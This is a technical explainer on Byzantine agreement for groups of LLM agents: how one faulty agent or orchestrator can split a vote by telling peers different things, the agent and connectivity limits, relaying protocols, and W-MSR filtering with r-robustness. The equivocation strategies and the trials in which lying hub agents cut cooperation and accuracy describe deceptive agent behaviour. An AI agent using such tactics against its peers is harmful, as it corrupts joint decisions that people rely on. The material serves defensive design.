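# Which communication networks let AI agents agree when one member tells different peers different things

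## How one agent can defeat a vote by telling its peers different things

A language agent is a program that decides what to say or do by querying a large language model. Developers often run several together. The agents exchange messages, criticise one another's answers and settle on a joint result, such as the likely cause of a software fault or the answer to a calculation. Some agents may be mistaken, broken or under an attacker's control, and the others usually cannot tell which.

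The general problem is older than language models, and computer scientists call it Byzantine agreement. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its name by describing an army camped around a city. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the loyal ones have to settle on a single plan although some generals are traitors. Whether they can depends on how many traitors there are, who can send messages to whom, and, more than one might expect, whether a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat.

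### A vote among five agents

Suppose five agents, A to E, must choose between answers X and Y. The rule is that each agent sends its vote to the other four, then adopts whichever answer has more votes, counting its own. A and B hold X, C and D hold Y, and all four follow the rule. E breaks it by sending "X" to A and B and "Y" to C and D.

| Agent | Hears from (or holds) A, B | Hears from (or holds) C, D | Hears from E | Count |
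|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, X | Y, Y | X | X wins 3–2 |
| B | X, X | Y, Y | X | X wins 3–2 |
| C | X, X | Y, Y | Y | Y wins 3–2 |
| D | X, X | Y, Y | Y | Y wins 3–2 |

Every honest agent counts a majority for the answer it already held. A and B finish with X, C and D finish with Y, and none of them has any sign that something went wrong. Voting again does not help, because the honest agents cast the same votes as before, and E can keep the four of them split for as long as it repeats its messages.

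Now suppose E can only post to a channel that everyone reads. It can still lie, but all four honest agents see the same post. If E posts X, they all count three to two for X, and if it posts Y, three to two for Y. If it posts nothing, they all see a tie, which a rule fixed in advance can break. E may decide the winner, but the honest agents all reach the same decision, and half of them wanted it anyway. Lamport and colleagues noted that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad".

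The split also requires a near-tie among the honest agents. If three of them had held X and one had held Y, every agent would have counted at least three votes for X, whatever E sent. In general, F liars can split a simple majority vote whenever the margin among the honest agents is smaller than F. For example, if two of seven agents are liars and the five honest agents favor X three to two, the liars can show some agents a 5–2 win for X and others a 4–3 win for Y.

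The vote fails because of the voting rule, not because there are five agents. Five agents can cope with one liar if they also relay to one another what they heard, since the minimum for F faulty agents is 3F + 1, or four for one liar. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) attributes this minimum to the liars' ability to say different things to different members. Lamport and colleagues set out two requirements for relaying. All honest agents must end up using the same list of votes, so an agent cannot just use the vote it received directly from each sender. And if a sender is honest, the vote on the list must be the one it sent. Otherwise, a liar could cancel an honest agent's vote by misreporting it.

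### Liars that must be consistent and liars that need not be

Equivocation means sending different versions of the same message to different recipients in the same round. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues describe it in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* as making conflicting statements to different processes. An honest agent follows the prescribed protocol, though its answer may still be wrong. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including equivocating. A broadcasting liar falls between the two, because it may lie freely but must send every neighbour the same message.

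*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, is the standard mathematical treatment, and it calls a liar that sends every neighbor the same message "malicious". The term is confusing at first, because a Byzantine agent can do everything a malicious one can and can also send different messages to different neighbors. The two are otherwise the same. Both may collude with other faulty agents, and the analysis assumes the worst case, in which they know the whole network and what the other agents intend to do.

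An agent can be Byzantine without bad intent. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies LeBlanc's definitions to language agents and counts two kinds as Byzantine: those that break the protocol, for instance by sending inconsistent information to different neighbours, and those that follow it but give unreliable answers. In the paper's main experiment, one of seven agents is an adversary and two more are honest agents running a weaker model. The filter uses F = 3, whereas counting only agents that break the protocol would give one.

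The communication medium often determines whether a faulty agent can tell its peers different things. A radio transmission reaches every receiver in range, so they all get the same message. Over point-to-point links, an attacker can send each neighbour a different one, as Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) point out in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches*. For language agents, the medium is the code that carries their messages. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, built a simulator that makes every faulty agent send the same message to all recipients, which they acknowledge is a restricted model. Such experiments, even those with "Byzantine" in the title, test agents that tell everyone the same lie, so their results provide little evidence about the attack in the table above.

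### Networks, rounds and the place of the faulty agents

A network consists of nodes, which here are the agents, and directed links between them. A link from j to i means that i receives messages from j, and j is called a neighbour of i. A two-way conversation needs two links, one in each direction.

The theorems mostly assume synchronous rounds. In each round every agent sends its current value, receives what its neighbours sent in that round, and only then updates. In the notation of LeBlanc and colleagues, lightly adapted, agent i computes

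$$x_i[t+1] = f_i\big(\{x_{j \to i}[t]\}\big),$$

where $x_{j \to i}[t]$ is the value that j sent to i in round t, the set runs over i's neighbours and i itself, and $f_i$ is the prescribed rule. The arrow is where equivocation enters. For an honest agent or a broadcasting liar, $x_{j \to i}$ is the same for every recipient i. For a Byzantine agent it can differ from one recipient to the next.

Lamport and colleagues also assume that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that it can detect when a message fails to come. The receiver can then substitute a default value, so a traitor gains little by staying silent. Working systems do not always run in rounds. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide to deployed designs, notes that one worker may finish in two minutes while another takes twenty. A designer who wants synchronous rounds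 has to make the software wait and set a deadline after which a message that hasn't arrived counts as missing.

The assumed maximum number of faulty agents, F, can be counted across the whole network (the F-total assumption) or among the neighbours of each honest agent (the F-local assumption). For example, suppose six agents, numbered 1 to 6, form a ring in which each exchanges messages with the agent on either side, and agents 1 and 4 are faulty. Agents 2 and 6 are next to agent 1, and agents 3 and 5 are next to agent 4. Each honest agent therefore has exactly one faulty neighbour, so the faulty set is 1-local even though it has two members. A ring of thirty could have ten faulty agents, one at every third position, and the faulty set would still be 1-local. In a network where every agent hears from every other, the two counts are the same because every faulty agent is a neighbour of every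 honest one.

A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits it. Removing agents cannot split a complete network of n agents, so its connectivity is defined as n − 1. A ring of four or more agents has connectivity 2. A star, in which one hub talks to everyone and the others talk only to the hub, has connectivity 1. Pirani and colleagues observe that a single random fault hits any given node with probability 1/n. Low connectivity may therefore be tolerable when faults are accidental, but an attacker who knows the layout will target the hub.

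### Agreement, range validity and truth

A "correct joint decision" has to meet several requirements at once. Suppose three honest agents start by estimating that a project will take 10, 12 and 14 days, and it actually takes 20.

If all three end with 12, they have reached agreement, which means that all honest agents finish with the same value, or with values as close as required. They have also achieved range validity, because 12 is between the lowest and highest values that honest agents started with, but their answer is still wrong. If a liar had led all three to 50, they would have reached agreement without range validity. If each had kept its first estimate, every value would have been in range, but the agents would not have agreed.

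LeBlanc and colleagues prove results about agreement and range validity, and they use a network of sensors to show when range validity is useful. If all the working sensors give readings within a narrow band, any value in the band is a reasonable estimate, but an attacker who can push the result outside the band can make the error arbitrarily large. Range validity is therefore a good substitute for truth when each honest agent is roughly right. That assumption is less safe for language agents than for sensors, because several copies of one model can share a mistake, and then the honest range may not contain the truth.

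Experimenters choose among these goals, and their success rates are comparable only when the goals match. Berdoz and colleagues ask their agents to agree on a number that has no right answer, and require the final number to be one that some honest agent proposed at the start. In the project example, 11 would have range validity but fail their test. They also count runs that end in a bad agreement separately from runs that reach no agreement before the deadline. Lee and colleagues use questions with a known answer and score whether the agents' answer is correct. Lamport and colleagues wanted the generals to avoid a bad plan, but they thought that condition "hard to formalize" and did not try to define a bad plan.

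Range validity requires values that can be ordered. For a choice between X and Y, it means only that the group must not end with Y if every honest agent starts with X. Paragraphs of prose have no such ordering, so a designer needs another standard for them.

### Who can equivocate in the common layouts

An agent can tell its peers different things only if at least two of them receive its messages and the software lets it address them separately. A diagram of who hears whom shows only whether the first condition is met.

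| Layout (four or more agents) | Who hears whom | Agents with several listeners | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent hears only the one before it | None | 1 |
| Ring | Each agent exchanges messages with two neighbours | All | 2 |
| Star | The hub hears everyone; the rest hear only the hub | The hub | 1 |
| All-to-all debate | Everyone hears everyone | All | n − 1 |

The strict chain suits work that passes through stages, and *ST-EVO* (2026) lists the software-writing systems MetaGPT and ChatDev as chains. No agent in a strict chain can equivocate, though any agent can corrupt everything that reaches the agents after it. But researchers use the word "chain" loosely. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) each agent sees the answers of all earlier agents, and in *COOP²* (2026) each speaker broadcasts to all the others. Early speakers then have many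 listeners, but all of them read the same text, so a liar can only tell them all the same lie. The chain in *Topology Matters* (2025) carries messages in both directions, so every agent except the two at the ends has two neighbours and could tell them different things.

In a ring, no agent's two neighbours are directly linked. If an agent lies to them, they can compare what it told them only by sending messages around the rest of the ring, through agents that may also be faulty.

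The star is the layout that matters most in practice. Its hub is usually an orchestrator, an agent that divides up a task, hands out the parts and assembles the results. Anthropic recommends starting with this design for most uses. An orchestrator equivocates when it gives two workers different accounts of the same thing, such as a vote count or a third worker's finding. Sending them different instructions, which it does routinely, is not equivocation. Only the hub can equivocate, because each worker communicates only with the hub. The workers cannot detect it, because everything they know about one another comes through the hub. Conflicting accounts could also arise by accident. Anthropic warns that details often get lost or summarised away as they pass through the orchestrator.

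Trials suggest that a faulty hub does more damage than a faulty worker even without equivocation. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four language agents play a game that rewards them most if all of them cooperate, with one liar who promised everyone cooperation and then defected. In a star network, the other players cooperated in 13% of their choices when the liar was the hub and in 28% when the liar was a worker. Cooperation was 24% in a star with no liar whose members knew the layout, so the lying worker made no visible difference and the lying hub roughly halved cooperation. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made six of seven agents faulty and varied the position of the good one. Final answers to safety questions were right 94% of the time with the good agent at the hub and 34% with a faulty hub. On arithmetic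 problems, the figures were 87% and 74%. Each of these comparisons rests on ten questions, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Extra links between the workers let them compare what the hub told each of them. *Topology Matters* includes a star whose outer workers are also linked in a ring, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests a "hybrid" layout with an orchestrator and some direct links between workers. However, any worker with two or more listeners can then also tell them different things.

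In an all-to-all debate, any agent can tell its peers different things if the software lets it write to each of them separately. The software in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* does not allow this, because after a first round of independent answers, the program itself gives each agent a list of all the others' answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature, off by default, that lets a team of agents write to each other directly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* gives the instruction "To reach everyone, send one message per recipient," and each message goes into the recipient's own mailbox file. One suggested use is to have five agents argue over rival explanations of a bug and write down whatever consensus emerges. This is nearly the same as the five-agent vote, and a faulty member could do there what E did. The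 documentation does not address whether a language agent would do so unprompted.

A shared document or database that all agents read is closer to a broadcast, because every agent sees the same entry as long as its writer cannot change it between reads.

### The designer's decisions

Someone designing such a group first decides how many faulty agents to plan for (F), whether to count them across the network or by neighbourhood, and whether they can equivocate. Those choices determine the smallest number of agents and links with which any protocol can succeed. The designer then chooses the rule each agent uses to combine the messages it receives. A filtering rule that uses only messages from an agent's own neighbours takes few resources to run, but connectivity alone is not enough for it to work. The network must also have a property called r-robustness, so the designer has to check that a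 given network has it or build one that does. The designer can also change how messages travel so that no agent can equivocate, which lowers the requirements. Groups that exchange written answers instead of numbers also need a way to decide which answers to discard. Trials are then needed to find out how language agents perform and whether they follow a fixed rule closely enough for the theorems to apply to them.

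## How many agents and links any protocol needs

Some groups are too small or too sparsely linked for any voting rule or debate format to protect them. If agents send private point-to-point messages and do not sign them, a protocol can guarantee agreement and range validity against F Byzantine agents only if

$$n \ge 3F+1 \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa \ge 2F+1,$$

where n is the number of agents and κ is the network's connectivity. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved the limit on agents, and Lamport and colleagues retold it in terms of generals two years later. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, added the limit on connectivity and proved that the two conditions together are sufficient, so every network that meets both has a protocol that works. Unforgeable signatures, or a channel that forces agents to broadcast,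 lower both limits.

The limit on agents surprised the engineers who encountered it, most of whom had assumed that three processors were enough to tolerate one fault, according to a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues. Pease and two colleagues were working on SIFT, a fault-tolerant aircraft computer whose designers had at first expected simple majority votes to settle clock times and sensor readings.

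Here F is the number of faulty agents in the whole network. The result also assumes that links run both ways, as *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) states. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) repeats the result for networks with one-way links, but the exact condition for those networks is different.

Turned around, the two inequalities give the largest number of Byzantine agents that a given network can tolerate:

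$$F_{\max} = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{3} \right\rfloor, \left\lfloor \frac{\kappa-1}{2} \right\rfloor\right).$$

For seven agents the results are as follows.

| Layout of seven agents | Connectivity | F allowed by number of agents | F allowed by connectivity | Largest F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring with extra links to the next agent but one | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
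| All-to-all | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A ring cannot tolerate even one Byzantine agent, however many members it has. Tolerating three requires at least ten agents in any layout, so the seven in Lee and colleagues' experiment were too few for the F of three they gave their filter.

The connectivity limit also sets a minimum number of links. Removing all of an agent's neighbours cuts it off, so each agent needs at least 2F + 1 neighbours. Four agents with F = 1 therefore need every possible link, and seven agents with F = 2 need at least 18 of the 21 possible links. Larger groups can be much sparser, since each of thirty agents still needs only five neighbours when F = 2.

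### Why three agents cannot cope with one liar

Suppose C tells A that its vote is Y, and B tells A that C voted X. Either B or C is lying, and A cannot tell which. This is the intuition behind the limit, but it does not rule out a cleverer exchange of messages. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious of such nonrigorous reasoning" because they have seen equally plausible proofs of false results.

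Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, gave an argument that is both short and rigorous. Assume that some protocol does work for three agents, A, B and C, when any one of them may be Byzantine. The protocol supplies a program for each agent. Now make two copies of each agent, start one copy with X and the other with Y, and connect the six in a ring:

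$$A_X - B_X - C_X - A_Y - B_Y - C_Y - (\text{back to } A_X)$$

Every agent in the ring has one neighbour of each of the other two kinds, as it would in a triangle, so its program runs normally. No agent in the ring lies. The protocol isn't guaranteed to work in a ring of six, but any two adjacent agents receive exactly the messages they could receive in a triangle whose third member is a liar. The protocol's guarantees for a triangle therefore apply to each adjacent pair, and applying them to three of these pairs is enough to produce a contradiction.

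- **B_X and C_X.** In the matching triangle, B and C are honest and both start with X. The liar is A, which sends B the messages of A_X and sends C the messages of A_Y. Range validity requires B and C to end with X.
- **A_Y and B_Y.** Here A and B are honest and both start with Y. The liar is C, which sends A the messages of C_X and sends B the messages of C_Y. Range validity requires A and B to end with Y.
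- **C_X and A_Y.** Here C is honest and starts with X, while A is honest and starts with Y. The liar is B, which sends C the messages of B_X and sends A the messages of B_Y. Agreement requires C and A to end with the same value.

But C_X has ended with X and A_Y has ended with Y, so the assumed protocol cannot exist.

A real liar could carry out this attack by simulating the four missing members of the ring and passing on their messages. The proof depends on equivocation, because the liar has to send its two peers different messages in each triangle. It holds however long the agents talk, and Pease and colleagues also showed, with a more laborious proof, that even unlimited rounds would not help.

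The same argument covers larger groups. If a protocol let six agents tolerate two liars, three agents could each simulate two of the six and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. In general, one can divide any group of 3F or fewer agents into three teams of at most F and treat each team as a single agent, so no such group can tolerate F liars.

Settling for approximate agreement does not reduce the number of agents needed either. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another, and within ten minutes of the time an honest commander orders. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also solve the exact problem, which is impossible. The commander would order "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant whose time came out near one of these would know what to do, and one whose time fell in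 between could ask the other lieutenant.

### Why a cut of 2F agents is too small

Suppose removing 2F agents would split the network into a left side and a right side. We can divide those agents into two teams of F, P and Q. Everything one side learns about the other comes through P or Q, and either team could consist entirely of liars.

Suppose the members of P are the liars. Every agent on the left starts with Y, and every agent on the right and in Q starts with X. P acts towards the left as if P and the whole right side had started with Y, and towards the right as if P and the whole left side had started with X. Q reports truthfully to both sides.

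The left side now has two conflicting accounts from two teams of equal size. If Q were the liars, every honest agent would have started with Y, and range validity would require Y. The left side cannot rule this out, so it must end with Y. The right side cannot rule out that Q are the liars either, but in that case every honest agent would have started with X, so it must end with X. The two sides therefore disagree, even though each chose the only value that was safe given what it knew.

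Joining two copies of the network proves this, as it did for the triangle. The agents in one copy start with X and those in the other with Y, and the links between the left side and Q cross from one copy to the other. Dolev (1981) proves the limit by reducing the network to four agents, two of which can reach each other only through the other two. Knowing that one of the middle two is faulty would not help the outer two, because they could not tell which.

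### One liar among four agents

Four agents connected by all six possible links can agree despite one liar if they exchange one extra round of messages. In Pease and colleagues' procedure, each agent sends its vote to the other three, then relays to each of them the votes it received from the other two. Every agent ends up with three reports of each peer's vote, one direct and two relayed. It records the vote that appears in at least two of those reports, or a fixed default if all three differ.

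Suppose A and B hold X, C holds Y, and D is the liar. D tells A "X" and tells B and C "Y". If a tie counts as Y, a simple vote fails: A counts three to one for X, while B and C each count a tie and choose Y. After the second round, the honest agents have these reports of D's vote:

| Agent | Heard from D | Relayed by the other two honest agents | Records for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | Y from B, Y from C | Y |
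| B | Y | X from A, Y from C | Y |
| C | Y | X from A, Y from B | Y |

D cannot distort the record of an honest agent's vote. If D tells B that A voted Y, B still has X from both A's own message and C's truthful report. All three honest agents therefore hold the same list (X, X, Y, Y), apply the same tie rule and choose Y.

The agents agree without all knowing who lied. A can tell that D lied, because B and C both contradict what D told A and at most one agent is faulty, but B can't tell, because either A or D may have lied to it.

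Honest agents can use the common list for more than votes, because applying any fixed function to identical lists gives identical results. If three honest agents estimate a project at 10, 12 and 14 days and the liar's entry is 1,000, the median is 13, within the honest range. If the liar tells each of them a different figure and they record a default of 0, the median is 11, also within that range.

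The same repair works for the five-agent vote that E split. When A, B, C and D tell each other what E told them, each has the reports X, X, Y, Y for E's vote, and all four break the tie the same way. Dolev (1981) uses almost the same example.

### Relaying when some links are missing

Agents without a direct link have to pass messages through other agents, which may alter the messages. To counter this, the sender can send copies along several disjoint paths, which share no agents except the sender and the receiver. In a network with connectivity κ, Menger's theorem guarantees at least κ such paths between any two agents.

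If the sender sends one copy of a message along each of 2F + 1 disjoint paths, F liars can spoil at most F copies, because each liar is on only one path. At least F + 1 copies arrive intact, and the receiver accepts the majority value. With only 2F paths, the receiver could get F copies of X and F copies of Y, leaving no majority.

The seven-agent ring with extra links shows how this works for F = 1. The agents are numbered 1 to 7 around the ring, and each is linked to the two nearest agents on each side. Agent 1 can reach agent 4 through agent 2, agent 3 or agent 6. If agent 3 lies, agent 4 receives two true copies of agent 1's answer and one false one. The plain ring has only two routes between them, one in each direction, so a single liar can leave agent 4 with one true copy and one false one.

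A liar might also try to forge the route. Under Dolev's rule, a relay adds the name of the neighbour it received a message from before passing the message on. A liar can invent the earlier part of a route, but the next honest relay will add the liar's name. Every message that has passed through a liar therefore names at least one liar, so F liars can produce at most F copies that appear to have travelled by separate routes.

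Relaying of this kind gives every pair of honest agents the equivalent of a reliable direct link. A faulty sender can still start different copies of a message with different values, so the agents exchange what they received and take majorities, as before. An incomplete network that meets both limits can therefore run a protocol designed for an all-to-all network.

### Rounds and messages

Fischer and Lynch (1982) first proved, in *A lower bound for the time to assure interactive consistency*, that exact agreement takes at least F + 1 rounds in the worst case. Fischer (1983) sketches the reasoning in *The Consensus Problem in Unreliable Distributed Systems*. Suppose a protocol always finished in F rounds. Then one could build a chain of possible runs, from one that must end in X to one that must end in Y, in which each run looks the same as the next to at least one honest agent. That agent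 must decide the same way in both runs, and the other honest agents must agree with it. Every run in the chain must therefore have the same outcome, which contradicts the different outcomes at its ends. Building the chain requires one faulty agent per round, so the argument does not apply to protocols that take F + 1 rounds.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, notes that the bound of F + 1 rounds holds even if faulty agents only crash. Protocols that use random choices can finish in a constant number of rounds on average, but some runs still take F + 1 rounds. In a network with missing links, each round must also last long enough for messages to travel the relay paths.

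The procedure for four agents already meets the bound, with two rounds for F = 1. Its extension to more liars by Lamport and colleagues also takes F + 1 rounds, but the number of reports rises steeply. In each further round, agents relay what others told them about what others had told them. Counting every report separately, for the smallest possible group and with every agent's vote included, gives:

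| F | Agents | Rounds | Reports in a simple vote | Reports with full relaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 36 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 42 | 1,092 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 90 | 36,090 |
| 4 | 13 | 5 | 156 | 1,408,992 |

Agents can bundle the reports for one recipient into a single message, but the messages then become very long. *An Efficient Algorithm for Byzantine Agreement without Authentication* (Dolev, Fischer and colleagues, 1982) avoids this with a protocol that takes 2F + 3 rounds and whose traffic grows only polynomially, roughly as nF + F³ log F bits. An agent repeats a second-hand claim only when F + 1 others support it, because at least one of those must be honest. It treats the claim as confirmed once 2F + 1 others support it, because at least F + 1 of those must be honest and every other agent will hear from them too.

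### Meeting the limits is not enough

The theorems establish that a correct protocol exists, but not every voting or debate procedure is one. Adding members to a debate until there are 3F + 1 of them therefore does not make it a Byzantine agreement protocol. The five-agent vote had one more agent than it needed and connectivity 4 where 3 was enough, yet E still split it. Anand and Pappas note that the theorem does not imply that language agents will agree under an arbitrary way of updating their answers. The agents they tested often failed to agree, even in groups large enough for a correct protocol to guarantee agreement.

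A group below the limits can still reach agreement. The proofs show that for any protocol such a group uses, some strategy defeats it, but a particular liar may never find that strategy. A trial in which three agents withstand one clumsy liar is therefore consistent with the theorem, and is little evidence that they would withstand a more capable one.

In protocols that guarantee agreement, each agent must know who the members are, which neighbour sent each message, and a correct upper bound F on the number of liars. Dolev and colleagues point out that if there are more than F liars, the protocol may fail without any honest agent noticing. Limits on message delay also matter. Fischer reports that when messages can take arbitrarily long, no protocol without randomness can guarantee agreement, even if the only possible fault is one agent stopping.

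Agents usually also need a map of the network so that they can plan disjoint routes. Dolev (1981) showed that they can manage without one by sending each message along every route that visits no agent twice. In an all-to-all network of ten agents, however, one receiver could then get 109,601 copies of a single value.

Agents also have to relay messages exactly. A language agent that paraphrased or misremembered a peer's vote would count as faulty even if the error was unintentional, so it would be safer to have ordinary code copy the messages.

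In the simplest version of a filtering rule such as W-MSR, each agent discards the most extreme of its neighbours' current values and averages the rest, without relaying messages or needing a map of the network. The honest agents' values draw steadily closer rather than matching exactly after a fixed number of rounds. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, describe the basic requirement for these rules as an upper bound on the number of faulty neighbours.

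## Discarding extreme values, and the networks in which it works

When agents repeatedly average their own number with their neighbours' numbers, one faulty agent can decide the outcome by sending the same number in every round. The others move towards that number until they reach it, even if it is far outside the range of their starting numbers. The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR) rule uses a filter to guard against this.

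### The rule step by step

LeBlanc and colleagues define the rule as follows. In every round, each honest agent

1. sends its current value to every agent that listens to it, and collects its neighbours' values;
2. discards the F largest of the values strictly above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
3. discards the F smallest of the values strictly below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F;
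4. replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and the values it has kept.

In symbols, the new value is

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in K_i[t]} w_{ij}[t]\, x_{j \to i}[t],$$

where $K_i[t]$ contains agent i and the neighbours whose values it kept. The weights add up to 1, and each is at least some fixed positive number α. Equal weights are the simplest choice.

Suppose F = 1 and an agent that holds 12 hears 10, 11, 14 and 1,000. It discards the largest value above its own, 1,000, and the smallest below, 10. It then averages 11, 12 and 14 to get its new value, 12.33.

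The agent needs only F and the values its neighbours have just sent. It keeps no record of earlier rounds and does not need to work out who lied. It also routinely discards honest values, as it may have done with the 10.

The idea goes back to *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1985), in which Dolev, Lynch and colleagues studied networks where every agent hears every other. In their version, an agent adds its own value to the list and removes the F largest and F smallest entries, which may include its own. It then averages the smallest remaining entry and every F-th entry after it. If F = 1 and an agent holding 10 hears 12, 13 and 14, it drops 10 and 14 and moves to 12.5. Under W-MSR, it drops only 14 and moves to 11.67. LeBlanc and colleagues prefer to keep the agent's own value because it is the only one the agent knows did not come from a liar.

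### Honest values never leave the honest range

W-MSR guarantees range validity on any network, provided no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbours. Let M be the highest value that any honest agent holds at the start of a round. Only faulty neighbours can send an honest agent values above M, so it receives at most F such values. These are the largest in its list and lie above its own value, so the agent discards all of them in step 2. By the same reasoning, it discards every value below the lowest honest value. The values it keeps are all in the honest range, and so is any average of them. The range therefore never widens from one round to the next.

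Discarding extreme values can work even if the agents don't identify the liar. If the liar sends a value within the range of the honest agents' values, some agents may keep it, but it does no more harm than an honest agent's value could.

If F is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if F = 1 and two liars both send 1,000, the agent that holds 12 discards one 1,000 but includes the other in its average.

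The rule also leaves a liar with considerable influence inside the range. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated fourteen agents and made the one with the most neighbours faulty. Under plain averaging, it kept the others from agreeing and drove them outside the range of their starting values, while under W-MSR they agreed on a value within that range. The researchers note that the faulty agent could still have led the others to any value between 0 and 1, the limits of the range, by starting at that value and never changing it. If the honest agents' estimates run from 10 to 14 days, a liar may be able to choose which answer in that range the group gives.

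Whether the agents agree depends on the network. An agent that hears from only a few others may discard every value it receives and keep its own. That is safe, but if every agent does this, the group will never agree.

### A well-connected network that never agrees

LeBlanc and colleagues show that connectivity does not determine whether a network lets W-MSR reach agreement, although it does for protocols that relay messages. Their example has eight agents in two groups of four, X and Y. Every agent exchanges messages with the other three in its own group and with two in the other group, which gives the network a connectivity of 5. For F = 2, agreement generally requires at least seven agents and a connectivity of at least 5, so a relaying protocol could reach agreement here despite two Byzantine agents.

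Suppose all eight agents run W-MSR with F = 2 and none of them lies. The agents in X start with 0 and those in Y start with 10. Each agent in X hears three 0s and two 10s. The two 10s are above its own value, so it discards both, averages four 0s and stays at 0. Each agent in Y discards its two 0s and stays at 10, and the same happens in every later round.

Connectivity counts the separate routes between agents, but a route is useful only if the agents along it relay messages unchanged. W-MSR agents don't relay messages. They send only their own current values. Values from group Y therefore can't affect group X, because that would require some agent in X to hear directly from more than two agents outside X, and no agent in X does.

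Adding agents does not solve the problem. Pirani and colleagues take two fully linked groups of equal size and link each agent to one partner in the other group. With 100 agents the connectivity is 50, yet the two groups may never agree with F = 1, even if no agent lies. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, give the hypercube as another example. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 agents and connectivity 10, but it can be divided into halves so that each agent has only one neighbour in the other half.

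### r-robustness

LeBlanc and colleagues replace connectivity with a measure of how many agents outside a group a single member hears from directly. They call a group **r-reachable** if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is **r-robust** if, for any two non-empty groups that share no members, at least one is r-reachable. The two groups need not include every agent, and agents in neither group count as outsiders to both.

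In the eight-agent network, X and Y are 2-reachable but not 3-reachable, so the network is not 3-robust. When F = 2, an agent may discard two values from outside its set that are both above or both below its own, so it needs a third on the same side to be sure of changing its value.

The definition considers groups in pairs because agreement needs only one of two opposed groups to move toward the other. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains that r-robustness with a large enough r ensures that new information enters at least one of any two groups. In that group, a single member must have at least r outside neighbours. If a group of ten has ten outside neighbours but each member hears only one of them, the group is only 1-reachable, and a filter with F = 1 can discard all ten outside values.

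An r-robust network has connectivity of at least r, but high connectivity does not ensure high robustness. LeBlanc and colleagues' eight-agent network has connectivity 5 but is only 2-robust, while another network they discuss has connectivity 3 and is 3-robust. A network of n agents can be at most ⌈n/2⌉-robust (n/2, rounded up), and an all-to-all network reaches that maximum. A network is 1-robust exactly when at least one agent's information can reach every other agent, which is all that plain averaging needs when nobody lies.

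### When the well-placed agent is the liar

r-robustness guarantees only one well-placed agent in a pair of groups, and that agent may be faulty. Take four agents with these links:

| Agent | Hears |
|---|---|
| A | B, C, D |
| B | A, C |
| C | A, D |
| D | A, C |

This network is 2-robust. Every agent hears at least two others, so any group of one is 2-reachable. If neither group is a single agent, both must be pairs, and A hears both members of the other pair, so A's pair is 2-reachable.

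Let F = 1, and let A be a liar that sends everyone 0 in every round. B starts at 0, while C and D start at 10. Each honest agent hears 0 and 10 and discards the value that differs from its own, so B stays at 0 and C and D stay at 10. The honest agents never agree, even though A sends them all the same value. If the agents are split into the groups {A, B} and {C, D}, only A has two neighbours outside its own group.

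To rule this out, LeBlanc and colleagues also count the well-placed agents. A network is **(r,s)-robust** if, for any two non-empty groups without a common member, at least one of these statements is true:

- every member of one group has r or more neighbours outside it;
- every member of the other group has r or more neighbours outside it;
- the two groups together contain at least s members that each have r or more neighbours outside their own group.

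The four-agent network above is not (2,2)-robust, because A is the only member of {A, B} or {C, D} with at least two neighbors outside its own group. If s is F + 1, F liars cannot be all of the well-placed agents. The conditions that require every member of a group to be well placed cover groups too small to supply s such agents. With s = 1, the definition reduces to ordinary r-robustness.

### Which networks are enough

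LeBlanc and colleagues proved theorems about agents that run W-MSR with parameter F. The rule succeeds if it achieves agreement and range validity for any starting values of the honest agents and any behavior by the faulty agents.

| Faulty agents | Necessary condition | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|
| At most F broadcasting liars in the whole network | Whole network is (F+1, F+1)-robust | The same |
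| At most F broadcasting liars among any honest agent's neighbours | Whole network is (F+1)-robust | Whole network is (2F+1)-robust |
| At most F Byzantine agents, counted either way | Honest subnetwork is (F+1)-robust | The same |

The honest subnetwork is what remains when the faulty agents and their links are removed. A designer does not know which agents will be faulty, so the Byzantine condition must hold for every set of faulty agents that the assumption about F allows.

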